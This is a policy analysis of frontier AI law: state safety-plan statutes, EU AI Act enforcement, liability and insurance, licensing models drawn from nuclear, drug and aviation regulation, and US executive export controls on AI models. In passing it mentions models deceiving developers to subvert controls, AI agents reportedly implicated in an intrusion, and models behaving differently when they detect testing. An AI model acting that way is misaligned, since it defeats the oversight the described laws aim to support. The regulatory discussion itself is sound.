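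Under SB 53, the plan must also explain how the company manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks. The public has no right to see these summaries. Employees who work on safety may tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not punish them for it.

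Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and the requirement probably would not have exposed the Hugging Face intrusion any sooner. Two of the four kinds of incident involve death or bodily injury, and a third requires a catastrophic risk to have materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents may have met that description, but if the 15 days had run from the alarm of 27 June, the report would not have been due until 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have been due by 30 June.

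SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a start-up that has raised billions but has few sales owes no civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to report incidents as the law requires.

SB 53 gives no official the power to block a release. Because the law leaves other remedies intact, the attorney general could perhaps ask a court to order compliance under California's general ban on unlawful business practices. Such an order would require the company to follow its plan, but would not stop a release that the plan allowed.

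### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher before it was amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's in many respects.

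The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of administering the law. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and a company needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

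No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Although this resembles a licence requirement, the Act gives the office no safety grounds for rejecting a statement, which covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that never filed would owe $1,000 a day plus its share of the office's costs.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The three states' laws now share the same core template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), call a significant step beyond the other two laws.

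Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted plan. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

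The company still chooses and pays its own auditor, though California legislators have considered other ways of organising private oversight in SB 813 and AB 1405. A more basic weakness is that the auditor checks whether the company has followed its plan, and the law sets no test of whether the plan is good enough. An auditor who thought a plan reckless would still have to report compliance if the company had followed it.

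### A plan the company can rewrite

Suppose a company's plan rules out releasing any model that lets more than 20% of novices complete a key step in making a weapon. A new model lets 30% do so. The company changes the limit in its plan to 35%, releases the model with the required summary of its tests, and publishes the new plan with a justification within 30 days. If it has not lied, it has probably complied with all three state laws. If the legislature had set the limit at 20%, the release would have been illegal regardless of the company's plan.

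A company that can be fined for falling short of its published plan has a reason to promise little in it. Publication still has some value, because employees, journalists and customers can see when a company loosens a limit and ask why. To avoid embarrassment, a company may keep a limit it would otherwise have dropped. But that pressure is weakest when a rival has just released something better and the company has the most to gain from changing its plan.

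California and New York both considered real standards first. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required annual outside audits from 2026, according to the summary on LegiPlex. SB 53 was "much narrower" and "very light-touch", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that it also once required annual audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them.

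An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

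Under an "unreasonable risk" standard, a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. Judges apply equally vague standards to surgeons and car makers, but those trades have long-established practices to compare a defendant with, and frontier AI has few. For now, the standard would work mainly in flagrant cases, such as a company publishing the weights of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. Even so, it would go further than current state laws.

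### The EU's duties and the Commission's powers

The EU AI Act has special duties for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks from the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can add others because of their capabilities or number of users, and the rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. (The Act exempts military and national-security uses.)

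Under *Article 55*, these companies must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, including risks from developing a model. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The duty to mitigate is closer to a legal standard than anything in the state laws, because a company may follow its own weak plan and still fail to mitigate a risk. Companies can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

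The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets it request documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when those documents and information are not enough. It may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model and its source code.

The strongest power is in *Article 93*, which lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It can also request safety measures if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The article doesn't attach that condition to withdrawal, even though withdrawal is more drastic. A court would probably still require strong evidence for a withdrawal, since EU measures must be proportionate.

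The Commission can back its request with fines. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission's power over the market applies only within the EU.

So far, the Commission's known steps are mostly preparatory. The Commission says it has opened a channel for companies that build on someone else's model to complain about the provider. It has also published a template for incident reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission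 does not appear to have fined any provider or forced a model off the market under these powers.

### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

Suppose it is March 2028 and all four laws apply in full. A California company with $5 billion in revenue is training a model above both compute thresholds, and its testers find that the model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The company cancels the release but lets its engineers keep using the model to write software.

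In California, the company must follow its plan's rules on internal use. If the plan forbids using such a model, the company can amend the plan first and publish the change within 30 days. The discovery is not a critical safety incident, since the model hasn't harmed or deceived anyone, so the 15-day deadline doesn't apply. The Office of Emergency Services would learn of the danger from the next quarterly summary, perhaps three months later, and could not order the company to stop. The public would probably hear nothing, because the company hasn't released the model and so owes no transparency report.

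New York's law applies if some of the engineers work there, and the company could avoid it by keeping the model out of the state. If the law applies, the office gets a similar summary and may pass it to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and reports from employees. A federal agency with stronger powers would therefore be more likely to find out through New York.

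In Illinois, an auditor would eventually examine the decision. If the last audit was in January 2028, the next would come about ten months after the discovery. The auditor could report that the company had broken its plan, and the attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If the company had amended the plan in time, the auditor might have no violation to report.

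Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends on what the company does with the model and where. The Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. If the model stays in California and the company never offers it in Europe, the Commission probably has no power over it. But a company can also place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service in the EU. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If engineers in Paris used the model in their daily work, the company would have a much weaker claim to be outside the Act.

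The Commission might still hear about the model, because providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It is unclear how that duty fits with the exclusion for research if a company never means to sell the model. Where the Act applies, the Commission could evaluate the model and request tighter safeguards. Withdrawing the model from the market would achieve little, because the danger comes from its use inside the company.

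### Paying for harm afterwards

If the company's model later helped someone carry out an attack, the victims could sue. In an American negligence case, they would normally have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this failure caused their injuries. Causation is often the hardest to prove, because the victims must show that the attacker would have failed, or done less damage, without the model. The company will argue that the crime was the attacker's own doing. If the attacker ran published weights at home, there may also be no record of what the model contributed.

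The state laws help victims only indirectly. A developer's failure to follow its safety plan could be good evidence of carelessness, and all three laws leave existing claims in place. But the New York and Illinois laws rule out private lawsuits for violations of the acts themselves. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

Product liability claims can be easier to win, because the victim may only have to show that the product was defective. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. A new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets judges presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases.

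Even if courts worked perfectly, the threat of liability would deter some disasters poorly, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an expected $50 million in damage a year but reduce the company's expected liability by only $5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

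| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected damage to society | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected payment by the company | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

For society, the safeguard is well worth the cost, but the company would be spending $20 million to save $5 million. A high stock-market value doesn't remove the problem, because much of a developer's value consists of expected future profits, which would largely disappear if it were to blame for a catastrophe.

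The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If a catastrophe would leave $90 billion of damage unpaid, and there were 100 such near misses for every catastrophe, an extra $900 million in each would cover the shortfall. But the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a near miss that did $5 million in damage could support an extra award of about $45 million at most.

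Compulsory insurance can also make the company face the whole cost. If it had to insure the full $100 billion at a price equal to the expected loss, its premium would be $100 million without the safeguard and $50 million with it, so it would buy the safeguard. Partial cover can be enough, and in this example the safeguard starts to pay for itself once insurance adds $30 billion to the company's own $10 billion.

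This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is effective and adjusts the premium to match. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance removes even the $5 million incentive. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance, and few would risk tens of billions of dollars on one customer. American nuclear operators handle large losses by pooling them, so the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute after a serious accident. Their insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion, which is about where the law caps the industry's liability and less than a fifth of the loss in this example.

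## How a licence to build or release works

American nuclear operators had already needed licences for about twenty years when Congress made them share the cost of one another's accidents. A licensing authority examines a danger before anyone gets hurt, so a licence can protect the public even from harm that no company could pay for. But every applicant has to wait, including those with a harmless product. How long they wait and how well the public is protected depend on details such as what triggers the requirement, who has to prove what, and whether the authority can revise its decision later.

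### The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

The United States first controlled nuclear energy through government ownership, which was stricter than licensing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the owner of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly every plant that produced it. A new Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians took over the wartime bomb factories, which contractors ran on its behalf. The Act allowed licences for civilian uses after the commission had reported on the likely social and economic effects and Congress had had 90 days to consider the report, but no company got a power reactor this way.

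Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to bring private money into nuclear power. Companies could then build and own reactors with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. A similar arrangement for AI might let companies train and sell models while the government kept custody of the weights until it trusted the companies' security. Seizing existing weights, however, would invite a property claim.

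### What sets off the requirement

The 1954 Act requires a licence for equipment that uses a significant amount of fissionable material. Under drug law, whether a product needs approval depends on what the seller intends it for, so the same powder may be a laboratory chemical in one catalogue and an unapproved medicine in another. Aviation law restricts an activity, so a company may build an airliner without permission, but nobody may fly it without a certificate.

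Intended use is a poor trigger for an AI licence because a general-purpose model has no particular intended use. The nuclear approach fits better because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to make. Most AI proposals therefore base the trigger on the amount of computation.

These laws also start at different stages. A chemist may create almost any new molecule, but a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 30 days to object before testing it on people. Nuclear law starts earlier, requiring a permit to build a reactor. A drug poses a danger once somebody takes it, but a half-built reactor in the wrong place is already a problem because its owner will be reluctant to abandon it.

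### Who has to prove what

The applicant normally does the testing and pays for it. The law also has to specify what happens if the evidence is incomplete or officials do nothing. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company withdrew its application in March 1962, thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Later that year Congress required companies to prove that every new drug worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

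Kelsey's success depended on her persistence, since the law would have turned an official's silence into a licence. A modern applicant has to satisfy the authority, and what counts as enough varies:

| | Nuclear reactor | Medicine | Airliner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What needs permission | Construction, then operation | Tests on people, then sale | Test flights, the design, mass production and each aircraft |
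| What the applicant must show | "Adequate protection" of public health and safety | Safety, and effectiveness in well-controlled trials | Compliance with detailed rules; a catastrophic failure must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours |
| Time | About four years for a licence for two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia (2008–2012) | Years of trials, then a review of usually 6–12 months | Five to nine years for a new type |
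| Cost | Over $500 million for one small-reactor design, according to its developer, NuScale | A median of about $985 million per new drug, counting failures and the cost of capital | About 200,000 hours of official work on the Boeing 787 |

The money figures overstate the cost of licensing, because a careful company would do some of this work anyway. The review times matter more for AI. A model may have a successor within ten months, so a review at the FDA's standard pace could last as long as the model's commercial life.

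### Licensing in two steps

A construction permit can make it harder to refuse the operating licence. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a group of companies start building Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor near Detroit, although its own expert committee had advised that there was not yet enough information to show the reactor could run safely. The commission planned to settle the open questions before the reactor started. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once an applicant has invested millions, the momentum is on its side. Fermi 1 got its operating licence, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, without harming anyone outside.

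An AI law that applied only at release would face the same momentum, since the developer would already have finished the model and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. That is a reason to also require a permit before training, which would state the conditions for release. The developer would then know, before spending the money, which results would stop the release.

### Conditions, inspection and withdrawal

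An authority can attach conditions to a licence when neither unconditional approval nor refusal would be right. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, but only doctors and pharmacists in a special programme could supply it, and patients had to use contraception. Aviation officials write *special conditions* when a design contains something their rules don't cover, as they did in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. In January 2013 two of the batteries overheated in a way the officials had not foreseen, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the installation.

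Inspection is most intensive for reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing work in 1975, keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. FDA inspectors visit drug factories, while the FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

Revoking a licence can take years. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on early evidence and required a larger trial. The trial found no benefit. FDA officials proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company asked for a hearing and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Regulators can act much faster when the danger is obvious. The FAA suspended the DC-10's certificate twelve days after a crash that killed 273 people in Chicago in May 1979, and restored it five weeks later. A release licence for a hosted AI model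 would need the faster procedure.

### Recombinant DNA and the city of Cambridge

Government can also control a technology by attaching conditions to research grants. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The guidelines sorted the experiments by risk, required stricter laboratory containment for the riskier ones and forbade a few. But the NIH could enforce them only through its funding, so a laboratory that took no federal money could ignore them. Several companies were already entering the field, and Congress debated bills that would have covered them but passed none.

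In February 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private laboratories. Harvard had wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, and in July 1976 the city council, led by Mayor Alfred Vellucci, asked for a three-month halt. The council set up a review board of residents, most of them with no background in the field, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council adopted those safeguards along with the guidelines and also banned experiments in the highest risk class. In 1981 it added a permit system as companies arrived.

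The ordinance didn't drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened a laboratory in Cambridge soon afterwards, and the city now has one of the world's densest clusters of such firms. Clear rules may have helped by settling a public dispute, though the nearby universities were surely the bigger attraction. For AI, funding conditions would achieve even less than they did in 1976, because frontier developers pay for their own research.

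### Proposals to license frontier AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that ordinary regulation would work poorly because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards and reporting duties, and discussed enforcing them through licences for release and possibly for training.

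In Smith's example of separate licences for each stage, Microsoft would need one for the data centre, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. A single licence with conditions for every stage would also work, as would a release licence that required a review of how the developer trained the model. The conditions could include secure hardware, protection against insiders, tests during training and monitoring after release. Smith considers giving the licensing role to the Commerce Department, which already handles export controls, or the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets.

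Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful AI models, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Such testing does not amount to a licence unless the law also specifies what result would stop a release.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a more detailed process, which borrows from the FDA and FAA and applies only to the largest projects. A developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue after that. Salvador identifies difficulties that drug regulators mostly don't have, including developers who deploy without approval, tests that may not be reliable, and the lack of an agreed standard for when a model is ready. He also wants safe models to leave the process quickly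 so that regulators have time to examine the dangerous ones closely.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest bill in Congress, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, combines a licence with a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. It was announced on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the announcement date as the date of introduction.

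The definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the sponsors' later statement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. The change matters because, under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have argued that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already illegal. OpenAI began releasing Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that equals human reasoning.

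Even the later wording doesn't specify which humans to compare a model with. A model might beat the average adult in 80 of 100 fields and the best expert in none. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable. The uncertainty is also a legal weakness, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give fair warning of what it forbids.

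The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The weapons criterion is specific enough to test, but the deception criterion is much too broad, because any competent chatbot can write a convincing lie. A workable version would cover only models that deceive their own developers to avoid control.

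For AI below the level of superintelligence, the bill would require licences for models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also inspect models and order companies to disconnect them from the internet, modify them or disable them. The sponsors' summary mentions no deadline for decisions. If the bill sets none, the licensing system would be easier to challenge as a prior restraint.

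The Standard explains that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or release one that was not already out, until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. This reverses the usual effect of official delay, because even a president who disliked regulation would have to staff the department to end the pause. The pause needs an exception for repairs, because developers fix many safety flaws by fine-tuning.

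The penalties are far heavier than those in California's law, which are capped at $1 million. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation, forfeit assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means forced dissolution.

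The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Both versions lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

### China's filing rules

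Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials test the service and may ask for changes, so although the rules call this a filing, it works much like a licence for a public chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024.

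A technical standard from 2024 sets unusually exact targets for applicants. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political subversion, discrimination and breach of privacy. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second target is a good idea for any country, because without it a developer could pass with a model that refuses everything.

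China's 2023 rules apply to models offered for public use in China, whatever their size. They exempt research, development and internal use that does not serve the public, so they would not have covered OpenAI's internal tests before the Hugging Face intrusion. The rules also mainly concern a model's output, so a model could meet them by refusing to answer politically sensitive questions, even if someone who downloaded its weights could easily remove its safeguards.

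### A threshold that wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement each year. Their range was five to fourteen months; halving every five months would be a little over a fivefold improvement each year.

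If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations needs 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. If it improves sixfold a year, the capability needs 10^26 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23. The table applies these figures to a 90-day training run, assuming each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

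| | Operations | Chips | Rent | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 10^26 | 32,000 | $139 million | 45 MW |
| After three years at threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | $5.1 million | 1.7 MW |
| After three years at sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | $640,000 | 0.2 MW |

A threshold fixed at 10^26 would therefore cover the first company to reach a dangerous capability and miss most of those that follow. Setting it at 10^25, as Sanders and Casar do, would delay this by about two years at the threefold rate and 15 months at the sixfold rate. To keep covering the same capability, the head of the new department would have to cut the threshold every year by two-thirds at the threefold rate, or by five-sixths at the sixfold rate. After a few years of such cuts, the law would apply to universities and small firms, most of them training harmless models.

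A count of training operations can also miss gains in capability. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model compute for longer on each question, without necessarily adding much to the count. Still, new capabilities have usually appeared first in expensive models, and a threshold lets officials identify those before training starts. A threshold is therefore a sensible rule for deciding who must notify the authority, though it is a poor test of which models are dangerous.

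### Testing what a model can do

A law could instead require a licence for any model that shows a dangerous capability, however little computation was used to train it. A test measures the danger directly and doesn't go out of date as training gets cheaper. But an authority would have to decide on a training licence before there is a model to test, relying on the developer's security and past record, and on predictions from smaller models. Smith wants tests at regular intervals during training, which would let an authority stop a run before the developer has spent the whole budget.

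Tests can also miss a capability they were designed to find. A model may fail a task because the testers prompted it poorly, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The developer has little reason to search hard for a capability that would disqualify it from the licence. An authority therefore needs access to a version without safeguards, and enough time and skill to try to elicit the model's most dangerous capabilities.

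Showing that safeguards work takes a lot of evidence. If a model passes all of n randomly chosen tests, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The authority would therefore need about three million passed tests, with no failures, to show that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one request in a million. Even that would not show that the safeguards hold against attackers, who reword a request until something works. Aircraft engineers can calculate their one-in-a-billion figure from the known failure rates of parts, but there is no equivalent method for AI.

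A compute threshold followed by a short screening test therefore works better than either alone. An authority should need some evidence of danger, such as a published result or a warning from an employee, to call in a model below the threshold. Smaller developers would dislike the uncertainty, but a good list of the relevant capabilities would reduce it.

### Hidden training and foreign models

A run with 32,000 chips is hard to hide because it draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes, and the chip maker, the power company and hundreds of employees know about it. Officials can compare chip sales and cloud-computing records with the licences they have issued. But a run with 150 chips fits into about 19 servers and could pass for ordinary business computing. Enforcement then depends mostly on insiders and on watching what developers offer to the public.

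Inspectors also need to know what a large data centre was doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The developer would hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors could catch a false record without repeating the whole run, but only if they knew where the chips were and nobody had tampered with them.

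Some proposals control the hardware instead. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). A construction ban would be easy to check from the air, but it would also block data centres for banks and hospitals, and developers could still train any model in existing ones. A bipartisan Senate bill would require an export licence for certain chips, which could limit what foreign developers can train.

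A country's licence can cover foreign companies that sell to its residents. The FDA inspects factories in India and China because a foreign drug maker needs its approval to enter the American market, and an AI authority could use the same leverage over foreign companies that offer hosted models. The law can also apply to American citizens abroad, as it already does when they want to help a foreign nuclear programme. Downloaded weights are much harder to control. A government can punish the cloud companies and businesses that use an unlicensed model, but it can't do much about someone who runs it at home.

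Refusing a licence protects the public less when foreign developers can publish the weights of comparable models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models. Suppose a licensing authority holds back an American model for ten months, and a foreign developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one after four. The refusal protects the public for those four months. For the other six, the American company keeps losing sales even though the public already faces the danger.

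Four months may still be useful. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, developers can use the time to repair the most important programs. The time is much less useful against biological weapons, because developing a new vaccine or improving the screening of DNA orders usually takes longer. An agreement between the main producing countries would do more than a longer national review. The Sanders and Casar bill would make such an agreement American policy, but its domestic pause would not have to wait for one.

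### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2026) calls the Sanders and Casar ban "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs. The history of drug approval partly supports this objection. Some patients died waiting for medicines that worked, and the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. The law probably explains only part of the fall, because new drugs also became rarer in countries that had not changed their laws.

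How cautious a licensing authority should be depends on who bears the risk. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the harm of approving a useless drug with that of refusing a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they concluded that the FDA should accept roughly a 25% chance of approving an ineffective drug, instead of the usual 2.5%. A dying patient who tries a useless drug loses little and has agreed to the risk. An authority that licenses AI has less reason to tolerate mistaken approvals, because the victims of a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help would not have agreed to the risk.

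A wrong refusal is also easier to correct. The developer can apply again with better evidence, and the public loses the benefits of the months in between. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits over two years before a better one replaced it. Six more months of testing would cost $2.5 billion. If the extra tests would catch 80% of dangerous models, and a dangerous one would do $1 trillion in damage, the delay is worth it when this model has more than about a 1 in 320 chance of being dangerous (2.5 / (0.8 × 1,000)).

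If the company hosted the model and could shut it down after the first signs of trouble, the damage might be a tenth as large, and the chance would have to exceed 1 in 32. An authority could therefore license hosted access fairly quickly and make the developer wait longer for permission to publish the weights. In the meantime, the public would get most of the benefit, and the authority would learn from real use what its tests had missed.

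## Control of AI releases by the US executive without a new statute

Congress has not set up an authority to license AI models. In June 2026, the Trump administration decided when Anthropic and OpenAI could offer their newest models to the public. It used a 2018 export-control statute to require Anthropic to get a licence, but only asked OpenAI to hold back. The president had signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing ten days before the administration acted against Anthropic.

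### Executive Order 14409

The order grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump signed it on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to set up a test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for sharing models with the government.

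The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask for that decision, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The president had planned a 90-day window but dropped it after industry leaders objected, according to R Street.

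All of this is voluntary and limited to cyber risk. The NSA could not designate a model on the grounds that it helped people make biological weapons, and the framework doesn't cover what a company does with a model internally. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't tune a model to score just below the threshold, but they also can't tell whether a model is covered until they ask.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This provision has little legal force. It bars officials from basing such a requirement on section 3, but it does not affect powers that Congress has given agencies in other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer could not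 sue over a breach of section 3(c).

### The letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night, although the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans.

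Lutnick had used an *"is informed" letter*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sends these letters privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department fairly regularly uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and often follows them with a public rule. Using one to restrict every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Bloomberg made the Anthropic letter public on 16 June.

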